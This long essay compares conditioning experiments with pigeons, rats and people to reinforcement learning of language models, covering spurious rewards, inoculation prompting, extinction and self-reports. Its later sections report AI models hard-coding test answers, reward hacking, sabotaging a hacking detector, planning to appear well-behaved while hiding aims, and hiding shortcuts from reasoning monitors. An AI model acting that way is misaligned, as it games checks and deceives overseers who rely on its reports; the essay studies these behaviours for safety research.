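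Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 solutions included code, which it could not run. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. During training with any of the uninformative rewards, the share with code rose to around 90% or more.

That shift cannot explain the whole gain. If solutions with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, a model that used code every time would have reached 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Random reward produced nearly twice that gain, so accuracy must also have improved in at least one of the two groups. The 11.5 points may also be an overestimate, since the model may have used code mainly on problems that suited it.

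The model had much of the ability before training. The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% compared with its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several papers of this kind, arguing that training should at least beat what the original model can do with a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training. If a random reward and an irrelevant prompt have similar effects, both may simply be moving the model away from a poor way of answering.

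### Clipping, contamination and accuracy

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random reward to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one batch can move the policy. GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch, and it compares the current probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with its probability when the policy wrote the answer.

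With a clipping limit of 20%, a token that started at a probability of 0.5 has bounds of 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6, clipping stops rewarded answers from pushing the probability up, and below 0.4, it stops unrewarded answers from pushing it down. Random pushes in the other direction continue, so they bring the probability back from either side. A token that started at 0.9 has bounds of 0.72 and 1.08. Because no probability can exceed 1, clipping never blocks an upward push on this token, but it does block downward pushes below 0.72, so the average push is upward. The same holds for every token that started above about 0.83, so random rewards make the policy's most likely choices even more likely. If those choices lead to good solutions, accuracy rises.

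*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that the confident choices were often memorised answers. Public test problems can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement, and only correct rewards gave stable gains.

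The contamination and clipping explanations are compatible. Clipping would explain how a random reward can strengthen outputs that were already likely, and contamination would explain why those outputs were so often correct. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also uses clipping to explain the strengthening. It disagrees with Shao and colleagues mainly about whether training brings out reasoning or recall.

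*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the tests should establish, because a model that had learned to reason better could also get those questions right after training.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third proposal. It argues that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models give fewer wrong answers that could be reinforced. If 90% of answers are right, 10% of the random rewards go to wrong ones, and if 20% are right, 80% do. The paper finds that clipping regulates how varied the policy's outputs are but provides no useful signal. A loss of variety sometimes accompanied a collapse and a gain in variety sometimes accompanied an improvement, but variety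 does not determine performance. The paper also reports that a stronger model from outside the Qwen-Math family improved in a setting where the possibly contaminated Qwen-Math model did not gain much. Having fewer wrong answers to reward explains why a strong model would be harmed less, but it explains a steady gain less well, because the average push from random rewards is zero at any accuracy.

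*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### The same answers and coin tosses for two checkpoints

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the learner from the effect of the answers it learns from. They used two published checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after a further 5 billion tokens of "mid-training" on selected, more task-focused text. The researchers generated arithmetic word problems, had each checkpoint write a set of answers, and assigned rewards by coin toss. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, so that two different learners received exactly the same answers and rewards. They repeated this 16 times, with 500 updates in each run.

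| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Mean gain over 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

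The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers. When each checkpoint was trained on its own answers, the later one gained a mean of 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. Both had received the same number of accidental rewards for wrong answers, so the accuracy of the answers cannot explain the difference. Memorised test items are also unlikely to explain gains on newly generated problems. Clipping is harder to rule out, because its effect depends on the probability the learner assigns to each token.

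The best runs give a different impression from the means. The most dramatic result, 80.0%, came from a condition with a mean gain of only 4.5 points. That run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 averaged about 0.4. In the condition with the mean gain of 13.7 points, the 15 runs besides the best one still gained nearly 12 points on average.

Another experiment used a checkpoint from further into mid-training, with an accuracy of 20.5%. The researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens and again assigned rewards by coin toss. In one condition, they kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the whole prompt was random. They ran each condition 32 times and tested the model on real problems. With the instruction, the best run reached 68.5%, though this does not describe a typical run. Without it, every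 recorded test in every run fell between 14.5% and 23%.

The instruction contained no information about correct answers, so it most likely made the model produce mathematical working and a clearly marked answer, both of which random rewards could then strengthen. Mao and colleagues accept that the improvement may be superficial. For example, the model may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

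A coin-toss reward provably carries no information about correctness, so the training runs would turn out the same under a different rule for judging answers. This guarantee covers the mean gains but not the best runs, because picking the best of 16 or 32 runs means checking them against correct answers, which reintroduces information about correctness.

OLMo-2's response to reward changed in stages over its training. An early checkpoint gained about half a point on average from either correct or random rewards. At the end of pretraining, the mean gain was 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. Just after mid-training began, random rewards brought a mean gain of 26.8 points, mostly from four of the eight runs. That gain did not last, and across 12 mid-training checkpoints the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, exceeding 10 points at only three.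 Random rewards are evidently an unreliable way to improve a model and can make it worse.

### How far the parallel goes

In both the pigeon and language-model experiments, the behavior that emerged depended on the learner's existing tendencies. Free food produced pecking and stepping in pigeons because pigeons forage that way, and moving the hopper to the floor changed the form of these movements. Random reward produced more Python in a model that already wrote Python. It improved arithmetic in a checkpoint trained on more mathematical text, but only when the prompt called for mathematics.

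Rewards affect pigeons and language models through different mechanisms. Food affects a hungry pigeon even if it arrives at perfectly regular intervals, because it sets off foraging. In GRPO, a reward matters only relative to the rewards for other answers, so giving every answer a reward of 1 would change nothing. Random rewards can change a language model because they differ between answers, but something like clipping or luck must then turn those differences into a trend.

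Luck seems to matter more for the models than for the pigeons. Timberlake and Lucas's birds behaved very similarly, whereas the later OLMo checkpoint, when trained on one set of answers, reached 80.0% in one run and barely improved in most of the others. Skinner's idea that reward accidentally strengthens whatever the learner happened to do therefore describes some of these training runs better than it describes the pigeons he proposed it for.

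### Superstition is not exploitation

Superstition and proxy exploitation can look alike because both produce a stable habit that doesn't achieve what the trainer wants. They differ in whether the reward is contingent on the habit. A superstitious pigeon that stopped bobbing its head would get just as much food, so ΔP is zero. In the earlier example of proxy exploitation, the answer with invented references outscored the careful one, so a policy that stopped inventing references would lose reward. That policy has correctly learned how the reward works, but the reward measures the wrong thing. Random errors in an otherwise informative verifier fit neither category, because they weaken a real contingency without removing it.

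A developer can tell the two apart by training a second copy of the model with the rewards shuffled among the answers to each prompt. The copy receives the same rewards overall, but they no longer depend on what it wrote, as in sham feedback. The developer needs to train each version several times because the OLMo results varied widely. If a habit such as writing unexecuted code spreads equally in both versions, the reward model did not cause it, so repairing the reward model will not remove it. If invented references spread only in the version trained on the real rewards, the policy is exploiting the reward model.

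## What the learner knows about how it earns reward

A policy that exploits its reward model may be unable to state the contingency it has learned. People can also learn a contingency without being able to state it, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how often this happens.

### A twitch too small to notice

In *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects* (1959), Hefferline, Keenan and Harford rewarded people for a thumb movement too small to see. Electrodes on the left hand measured the muscle's voltage, and an experimenter watched it on a meter. For each person, the experimenter chose to reward a brief jump of 1, 2 or 3 millionths of a volt that occurred at most once every minute or two.

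Twelve adults, three with each set of instructions, each lay back in a chair and listened to music. After ten minutes, a loud hum began over the music. Each twitch of the chosen size stopped the hum for 15 seconds or, if it was already off, delayed its return by 15 seconds. Ending an unpleasant noise can reinforce behaviour, just as food can.

| What the experimenters told them | What happened |
|---|---|
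| The study is about noise and body tension, so just listen | All three made the small twitch more often |
| An invisible response stops the noise, so try to find it | All three made it more often, though two soon stopped searching |
| The response is a tiny twitch of the left thumb | One of the three made it more often |
| The same, with a meter to watch for the first half-hour | All three made it more often and earned the most rewards |

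The people in the first group thought they had no influence over the noise, and seemed astounded to learn otherwise. Knowing the answer hindered two people in the third group, who kept twitching their thumbs on purpose. Those movements were too large to count and left little opportunity for the small ones. The third person in the group misunderstood the instructions and slowly pressed an imaginary button, which may have kept the hand quiet enough for small twitches to occur. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a post on the blog of the Association for Behavior Analysis International, states that all four groups performed similarly, but the 1959 report contradicts this.

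The sample was small, and the researchers had to discard the records of another twelve people because of faulty equipment, interference or fidgeting. The experimenter also judged the twitches by eye. In a final test, the hum played continuously and twitching no longer stopped it, and the twitches became rarer. This suggests that the hum had not caused the twitches simply by making people tense, because tension should have kept them frequent.

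The experiment is good evidence that people can learn a rewarded response without noticing it. The three Warsaw students who used their muscles but did not mention it may therefore have been reporting honestly.

### Wrong theories that earn rewards

Many experiments on unnoticed learning used speech. In 1955 Joel Greenspoon asked students to say whatever words came to mind, and murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun. Plural nouns became more common, although most of the students could not say what had prompted the murmurs. Critics replied that the interviews were not thorough enough to show that the students were unaware.

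In 1961 Don Dulany suggested that the interviews had missed correlated hypotheses, wrong theories that may still lead a participant to behave in ways that overlap with the rewarded behaviour. For example, a participant says "diamonds", hears a murmur and concludes that the experimenter wants jewels. They go on to say "rubies" and "emeralds" and hear more murmurs, because the experimenter is rewarding plurals.

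Suppose that 60% of the words people say while listing things of one kind are plural nouns, compared with 20% of their other words. A participant who spends 30% of the time on such lists will produce 32% plurals. If they act on the theory about jewels and spend 80% of the time on lists, plurals rise to 52%. The theory also seems right to them, because listing brings three times as many murmurs per word as other talk. An interviewer who asks only about plurals would conclude that this person had learned without awareness.

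Dulany's results fitted this account. The use of plurals increased most among people who thought the murmur was a signal to stay within a category. It increased moderately among those who reported staying in a category but did not connect this to the murmur. People who reported no hypothesis did not differ significantly from the controls.

The theories may not have caused the increase, since people might have noticed that they were listing jewels and then invented a reason. Some later experiments also found an effect in people who seemed unaware of what was being rewarded. In 1974 William Brewer nevertheless concluded that there was no convincing evidence of conditioning in adult humans, arguing that conscious thought produced the apparent effects.

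The results from Hefferline and colleagues' first group are hard to reconcile with Brewer's conclusion, because those participants weren't trying to control anything. One member of the second group fits Dulany's account better. This person claimed to have found a sequence that worked: slight rowing movements with both hands, tiny wriggles of the ankles, a shift of the jaw to the left, breathing out and then waiting. Most of the sequence was irrelevant, but the rowing could easily have included the required thumb twitch.

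Experiments on Pavlovian conditioning, where a signal predicts an event whatever the person does, suggest that awareness matters more in some tasks than in others. In *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, many people did not notice which pictures came before a puff of air to the eye, and they did not learn to blink at them. Telling people about the connection greatly increased both awareness and blinking. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed awareness themselves. But in *Unconscious Conditioning*, Greenwald and De Houwer found some learning with letter strings that most participants could not see. When the strings were clearly visible, only people who were aware of the pairings learned.

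### A wrong theory inside the reward model

A correlated hypothesis does not have to be conscious. A reward model that favours length and confidence has in effect learned one, because these features often accompany the quality that raters prefer. Wang and colleagues call these features "survivor features".

A student in Greenspoon's experiment who thought the murmurs were for naming jewels could discover the mistake by switching from "rubies" to "ruby". The murmurs would stop, because the experimenter was rewarding plural nouns. In reward-model training, the mistake is in the reward model, which determines the reward, so further training will not correct a policy that pads its answers.

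The developer sees something similar to what Greenspoon saw. As long as padding and quality go together, both rise with the score, and the policy seems to be learning quality. The difference between learning padding and learning quality shows up only in answers that have one without the other, such as a long answer with no useful content.

### Knowing that there is a grader

A learner can also have a theory about the person or system that gives the reward. *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment* (Page, 1969) re-examined a procedure that seemed to condition attitudes to nonsense syllables by pairing the syllables with meaningful words. Participants' ratings were more closely related to whether they had guessed what the experimenter wanted than to whether they had noticed the pairings. Page concluded that they had been cooperating with the experimenter.

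AI researchers use the term reward seeker for a model that has come to pursue whatever produces its reward, such as the grader's approval, instead of the task. To test for this, Apollo Research and OpenAI take copies of a model from different points in its training by reward and use invented documents to teach each copy what its grader likes and what someone else, such as the user, likes. They then check whether later copies are more likely to do what the grader likes. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after training with a verifier, and did not find the effect, so training by reward evidently does not always produce it.

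Some models reason about their training. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and in others it considered that possibility and went ahead anyway. It also used its own behaviour as evidence of what training had rewarded, as a participant might after noticing that they keep naming jewels.

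Exploitation can begin without such reasoning, but knowledge of the grader can speed it up by changing which answers the model writes. In the earlier coding example, an exploit with a small advantage took about 540 updates to grow from 1% to 50% of attempts. If the model understands the tests well enough to start by trying the exploit 10% of the time, the exploit reaches 50% in about 66 updates.

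### Rules that outlast the contingency

Skinner distinguished behaviour shaped by consequences from behaviour that follows a rule, such as an instruction. The two can look identical until the conditions for reward change. In 1981 Eliot Shimoff, Charles Catania and Byron Matthews had students press a button for points under a schedule that rewarded slow pressing. They shaped the slow pace in some students and told others to press slowly. When they removed the requirement to go slowly, the students with shaped behaviour generally sped up, while those following the instruction generally did not.

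Part of the explanation is that following a rule can hide the evidence against it. A student who always presses slowly never finds out that pressing faster would now earn more. In 1979 Mark Galizio published experiments in which people turned a handle to avoid losing money, and labels showed how often they needed to turn it. People kept following labels that had become wrong as long as doing so lost them no money, but they soon stopped when it led to losses.

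A language model in training has the same problem with evidence. If an instruction in the prompt makes every sampled answer follow one approach, the rewards provide no information about any other approach. A person usually keeps following a rule because they remember it, but a developer can remove the instruction from the model's prompt after training. The model's behavior then depends on how training with the instruction changed its parameters.

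### Asking for the exploit during training

In inoculation prompting, developers who suspect that their training data contain an exploit add an instruction telling the model to use it, train the model, and then remove the instruction. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no reward.

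In one experiment, researchers trained copies of Qwen-2-7B, a base model without instruction training, on solutions to programming problems. Every solution passed the single test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. They trained some copies on the original prompts and "inoculated" others by adding an instruction to write code that would work only on the visible test. When tested without that instruction, the inoculated copies wrote more correct solutions and fewer hard-coded ones than the other copies. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model did better than before training. It had probably also learned to follow instructions and write valid code from the hard-coded examples.

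In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues deliberately created a correlated hypothesis. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, on data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. They reversed this relation in the test data, so a model that relied on ambience would do badly. An instruction during training that described the false pattern restored most of the lost accuracy, while instructions about a different feature, such as food, worked much less well.

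One explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. In a simple softmax model, imitation raises the logit of the example answer by 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. If the model would write the exploit 2% of the time, the logit rises by 0.98. If an instruction raises that probability to 80%, the logit rises by only 0.20, so there is less change to carry over to prompts without the instruction.

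This predicts that instructions which bring out the exploit more strongly before training should also protect better against it. Across four settings, Wichers and colleagues found that the two correlated at 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. But none of their prompts made the Qwen model hard-code its answers before training, and inoculation still worked on it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out harmful traits before training, perhaps because the models refuse. So inoculation must work partly in some other way.

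Under Skinner's three-term contingency, the instruction might act like the red light in the pigeon's chamber, and the model would learn to write exploits only when the instruction is present. But a pigeon could learn this with a light of any colour, while the instruction's effect on a language model depends heavily on its meaning. When Wichers and colleagues added irrelevant instructions, such as one against using C#, the model learned to exploit the tests much as before.

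Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) independently tested the same method in *Inoculation Prompting* and showed how selective it can be. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction to use capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitalisation.

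They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model express hostile or harmful views on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this effect in three settings. The instruction described malice in general and not the narrow fault, so the models still learned that fault and showed it without the prompt.

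Inoculation has several limits. A developer has to know which exploit to name, and small changes in wording can matter. In an experiment on models agreeing with users' mistakes, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more likely to misbehave on request. Tan and colleagues found that prompts they had not used in training could still bring out broad misalignment if the prompts described the model as a writer of insecure code. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training, perhaps because the model gradually loses its original understanding of the instruction.

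### Reward hacking in Anthropic's production training

Neither group tested whether inoculation works when the model discovers an exploit and practises it for reward. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They first gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early with a code that signals success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

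The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour on unrelated safety tests got worse at about the same time. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, its reasoning in about half of the answers included plans to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims, though nobody had rewarded this or the sabotage.

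The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of tasks by the end, but its misalignment on the other tests was 75% to 90% lower.

In Skinner's terms, the response and contingency were almost unchanged, since the same code earned the same reward. The instruction changed what else the model learned from earning that reward. Similarly, people can bluff at poker without becoming less honest elsewhere. A definition of behaviour by its effect on the environment cannot distinguish a permitted exploit from a forbidden one, because both have the same effect on the tests.

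The benefit of the instruction in this experiment is more certain than the size of the danger. Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) reproduced the study with open models from the Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS families. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but broader misalignment appeared only in some models and runs. Permission to cheat also doesn't help a developer who mainly wants working code, because the model cheats as much with permission as without it.

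### Rewarding an act and rewarding a report of it

A trainer who cannot see a behaviour may instead reward the learner's report of it. Psychologists call the match between reports and behaviour say-do correspondence. In 1968 Todd Risley and Betty Hart offered preschool children a snack for saying that they had played with particular materials earlier that day. The children said so more often but did not play with the materials more. When they got the snack only if the report was true, they began to play with the materials more.

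The idea of a response class predicts the children's first response. Saying "I played with the blocks" earned the reward whether or not it was true, and it took less effort than playing. Rewarding true reports worked because a teacher had watched the children play and could check the reports.

Rewarding speech can sometimes change behaviour as well. In a 1982 experiment, Catania, Matthews and Shimoff asked students to write guesses about how to earn points by pressing buttons, and shaped the guesses by giving points for them too. Students whose guesses were shaped towards pressing slowly usually pressed slowly, even when pressing faster would have earned more. These students were writing a rule they could then follow, whereas the children were describing something that had already happened.

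Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, so developers can reward or punish what the models report about their thinking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

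During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

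The 61% fall in suspicious words overstates how much the model concealed. The share of shortcuts that it mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative decline of only 28%. The model may have used fewer suspicious words each time while still revealing what it was doing. A developer who counted only those words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

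A small example shows how a penalty on reports can have this effect. Suppose that 60% of a model's attempts are honest and earn 0.5 on average. Another 35.5% use a shortcut and mention it, and 4.5% use it silently. Every shortcut earns 1, but mentioning it costs 0.6. The average reward is 0.487, and the policy-gradient formula gives these pushes, leaving out the step size:

| Attempt | Probability | Reward | Push when mentions are penalised | Push when all shortcuts are penalised |
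|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.600 | 0.5 | +0.008 | +0.024 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.355 | 0.4 | −0.031 | −0.021 |
| Shortcut, silent | 0.045 | 1.0 | +0.023 | −0.003 |

Training pushes the model toward the silent shortcut nearly three times as strongly as toward honest work, although the model uses the shortcut far less often. In the last column, silent shortcuts also lose 0.6 and earn 0.4, so only honest work gains. Applying that penalty requires a way to detect shortcuts without relying on the model's own account of them. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

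### What a self-report can establish

Models sometimes leave what influenced their answers out of their reasoning, even when nobody has penalised them for mentioning it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports an experiment where researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Some instead wrote elaborate justifications for the wrong answer.

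Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises a 2025 OpenAI experiment on a model that cheated by ending its tests early. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cases, and one that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%.

A developer usually learns much more from a model's admission than from its silence. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20% of its answers and never claims to have taken one when it hasn't. An answer with an admission then certainly contains a shortcut. The chance that a silent answer contains one depends on how often the model admits its shortcuts. If it admits 88.8% of them, as at the start of Google's run, the chance is 2.7%. At 63.6%, the rate at the end, it is 8.3%. If the model admits only a quarter, the chance is 16%, not far below the original 20%.

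Real admissions are less conclusive, because people and models can be wrong about what they do. The participant who reported rowing movements in Hefferline and colleagues' experiment sincerely described a method that was mostly irrelevant to stopping the noise. Such a report is a hypothesis about the strategy. A researcher could test this one by asking the person to keep their ankles and jaw still and checking whether the noise stops anyway.

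Anthropic's researchers detected the model's use of a hint by asking the same question with and without the hint and comparing the answers. Changing the treadmill's speed revealed the rats' routine in the same way. The method works even when the learner cannot or does not report its strategy, but the researcher has to know what to change.

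## Extinction and the return of exploits

A developer who finds an exploit will normally stop rewarding it. Psychologists have done the same with lever presses and key pecks for decades, and they call the resulting decline extinction. The behaviour usually declines, but it may increase briefly first, and it often comes back later.

### Just after reward stops

Psychologists call a temporary increase in a behaviour at the start of extinction an extinction burst. According to *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995), bursts occurred in 24% of 113 sets of data, mostly from treatments for behaviour disorders. The figure was 36% when extinction was the only treatment and 12% when therapists combined it with other procedures.

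Some bursts are large. In *Menthol facilitates the intravenous self-administration of nicotine in rats*, rats licked a spout to get menthol and an infusion of nicotine. When the rewards stopped, they licked six times as much as before, and the increase lasted for two more sessions. Rats that had received menthol with salt water instead of nicotine showed no burst.

Other bursts may come from the way researchers count presses. A rat that spends half of each minute eating and presses once a second the rest of the time makes 30 presses a minute. If the food stops and the rat presses at the same pace for the whole minute, the count doubles to 60. *Extinction Bursts Reexamined* (Toler, 2025) reports two experiments in which bursts shrank or disappeared once eating time was accounted for.

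Whether responding appears to increase in extinction also depends on the period it is compared with. Alessandri and Lattal (2025), in *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, paid 15 students for pressing a sensor with a set force, then stopped paying. The students generally produced higher peaks of force in the first minute of extinction than in the last minute of paid pressing. But only five ever exceeded the highest peak they had produced after the first two minutes of the paid period.

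A policy-gradient learner spends no time consuming its rewards, so it should not show that kind of burst. Under GRPO, stopping all reward makes every advantage zero, so the exploit keeps its current probability. To make the exploit less likely, a developer has to reward other answers more than the exploit.

Extinction also makes behaviour more varied. Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, gave six rats a row of five levers and rewarded presses on the middle one. They measured variety with the formula

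U = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of presses on each lever. U is 0 if a rat uses one lever only and about 2.3 if it uses all five equally. It ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 during training and from 1.1 to 2 during extinction, when the rats pressed far less often but spread their presses more widely. Variation of this kind can help an animal discover what earns food now. It can also help a learner discover another unintended route.

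### How extinguished behaviour comes back

A break alone can bring back an extinguished behavior, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes an experiment in which students clicked a mouse to shoot enemy vehicles in a computer game. They clicked more than 100 times a minute while shooting worked and fewer than 20 times a minute after it stopped working. When they returned 48 hours later, they clicked more than 40 times a minute, although shooting still did not work.

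Extinguished behaviour can also return in a different place, an effect called renewal. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) trained 32 rats to press a lever for food in one chamber. They then gave half the rats four sessions without food in the same chamber, and the other half four in a chamber with a different smell, floor and wall pattern. They tested every rat in both chambers, still without food. Rats that had undergone extinction in the second chamber pressed more than ten times as much when they returned to the first.

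In reinstatement, free rewards bring back an extinguished behaviour. Skinner's pigeon began hopping again when free food returned. This is an early but unusual case, because the food had never depended on hopping.

Resurgence is the return of an earlier behaviour when its replacement stops being rewarded. In another experiment that Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues describe, adults pressed an on-screen button more than 100 times a minute for points worth money. The researchers then stopped rewarding that button and rewarded a different one, and presses on the first fell to zero. When the second button stopped earning points too, the adults pressed the first again, about 40 times a minute.

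These effects can add up. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues taught 80 students to destroy planes by clicking one key, then made only a second key work. Clicking on the first key increased after a two-day break and also when the second key stopped working. Students who experienced neither showed no increase, while those who experienced both showed the largest increase, roughly the sum of the two separate ones.

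### New learning on top of the old

If pressing returns after extinction, that suggests extinction did not erase what the animal had learned. But a rat put back in its training chamber might press again just because it associates that chamber with food. Bouton and colleagues' other rats, which had both learned to press and undergone extinction in the first chamber, provide better evidence. When tested in the second chamber, where pressing had never earned anything, they pressed 67.2% more than in the first, and all 16 showed an increase.

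Rats that moved to the second chamber straight after training pressed less than rats that stayed where they were, so the second chamber did not itself encourage pressing. Most likely, the rats that went through extinction had learned not to press in the chamber where pressing had stopped working, and this learning had less influence elsewhere. In a second experiment, Bouton and colleagues gave some rats 12 sessions of extinction instead of four. These rats pressed less overall, but leaving the extinction chamber still increased their pressing, and the researchers found no sign that the extra sessions had weakened this effect.

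Experiments with pigeons and people fit this account. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* concludes that extinction must at least partly consist of learning to withhold behaviour in a particular context. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* notes that exposure therapy, which uses extinction to treat phobias, is less effective after a change of context. These results show only that much of the original learning survives extinction, so some of it may still fade.

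A language model could show something like renewal. Training it to avoid an exploit on one kind of prompt changes parameters that it also uses for other prompts, but the effect may not fully carry over to them. Spontaneous recovery is less plausible, because a model's parameters do not change between training runs. Free reward should have no effect under GRPO, because it leaves the advantages unchanged.

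### The partial reinforcement extinction effect

Animals usually take longer to give up a behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time than one that was rewarded every time. *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* credits the discovery of this partial reinforcement extinction effect to Humphreys and says that most of the evidence comes from animals. Honey bees show a similar effect. In *An Assessment of Fixed Interval Timing in Free-Flying Honey Bees*, bees that had to wait 15 or 30 seconds between rewards generally responded more during extinction than bees rewarded for every response. But bees on longer schedules dropped out before the extinction test.

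The effect is surprising, because a simple learning rule predicts the opposite. Suppose an animal keeps an estimate V of what a response is worth and updates it after each trial:

V ← V + 0.1 × (R − V)

Here R is 1 if the response is rewarded and 0 if not, and 0.1 is the learning rate. A response that is always rewarded ends up with a value V of 1.0, and one that is rewarded half the time settles around 0.5. When reward stops, each trial multiplies V by 0.9. If the animal stops responding once V falls to 0.1, the response that started at 1.0 lasts 22 trials and the one that started at 0.5 lasts 16.

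A policy-gradient model leads to the same wrong prediction. In one example, a policy starts out choosing an exploit half the time and an honest attempt the other half. Honest attempts earn 0.2 on average throughout. In one run the exploit always earns 1, and in another it earns 1 half the time. With a step size of 1 and the average updates from the earlier coding example, 50 updates raise the exploit's share to about 99% in the first run and 96% in the second. After the developer fixes the reward so that the exploit earns nothing, its share takes about 200 more updates to fall back to 50% in the first run and about 75 in the second.

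The exploit lasts longer in the first run because steady reward made it more common. If the developer had trained both policies until the exploit made up the same share of answers, it would decline equally fast in both. This policy stores only how likely each answer is, not whether the exploit used to earn its reward every time or only occasionally.

### What animals may have that a policy lacks

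One explanation for animals' persistence is that intermittent reward makes it harder to notice when reward has stopped. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes a version of this idea in which persistence depends on how many expected rewards fail to arrive. If a response has always earned food, a single failure is a clear sign of change. If it has earned food half the time, five failures in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If it has earned food one time in ten, it takes 29 failures in a row before the probability of such a run falls below 5%.

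To behave this way, a policy would need to store how often an exploit used to work and compare that with recent results. Some training methods keep a running estimate of expected reward, but they use it as a baseline, which does not change the average update and so cannot produce this persistence.

Another explanation involves the memory of recent failures. *Avian Emotions* describes how an animal that receives rewards close together may still remember the last trial when it begins the next. An animal rewarded intermittently has often earned food just after a failure, so it has learned to respond after failing, and extinction resembles its training. Extinction is a bigger change for an animal rewarded every time, because it has never had to respond after a failure.

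A language model that answers separate prompts has no such memory. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes the usual setup, in which the policy's only input is the text so far and does not include its reward. A coding agent is different if it can run tests and the failures appear in its input. If training often rewards it for trying again after failed attempts, it may learn to keep trying an exploit that no longer works. This explanation is therefore the easiest to apply to language models.

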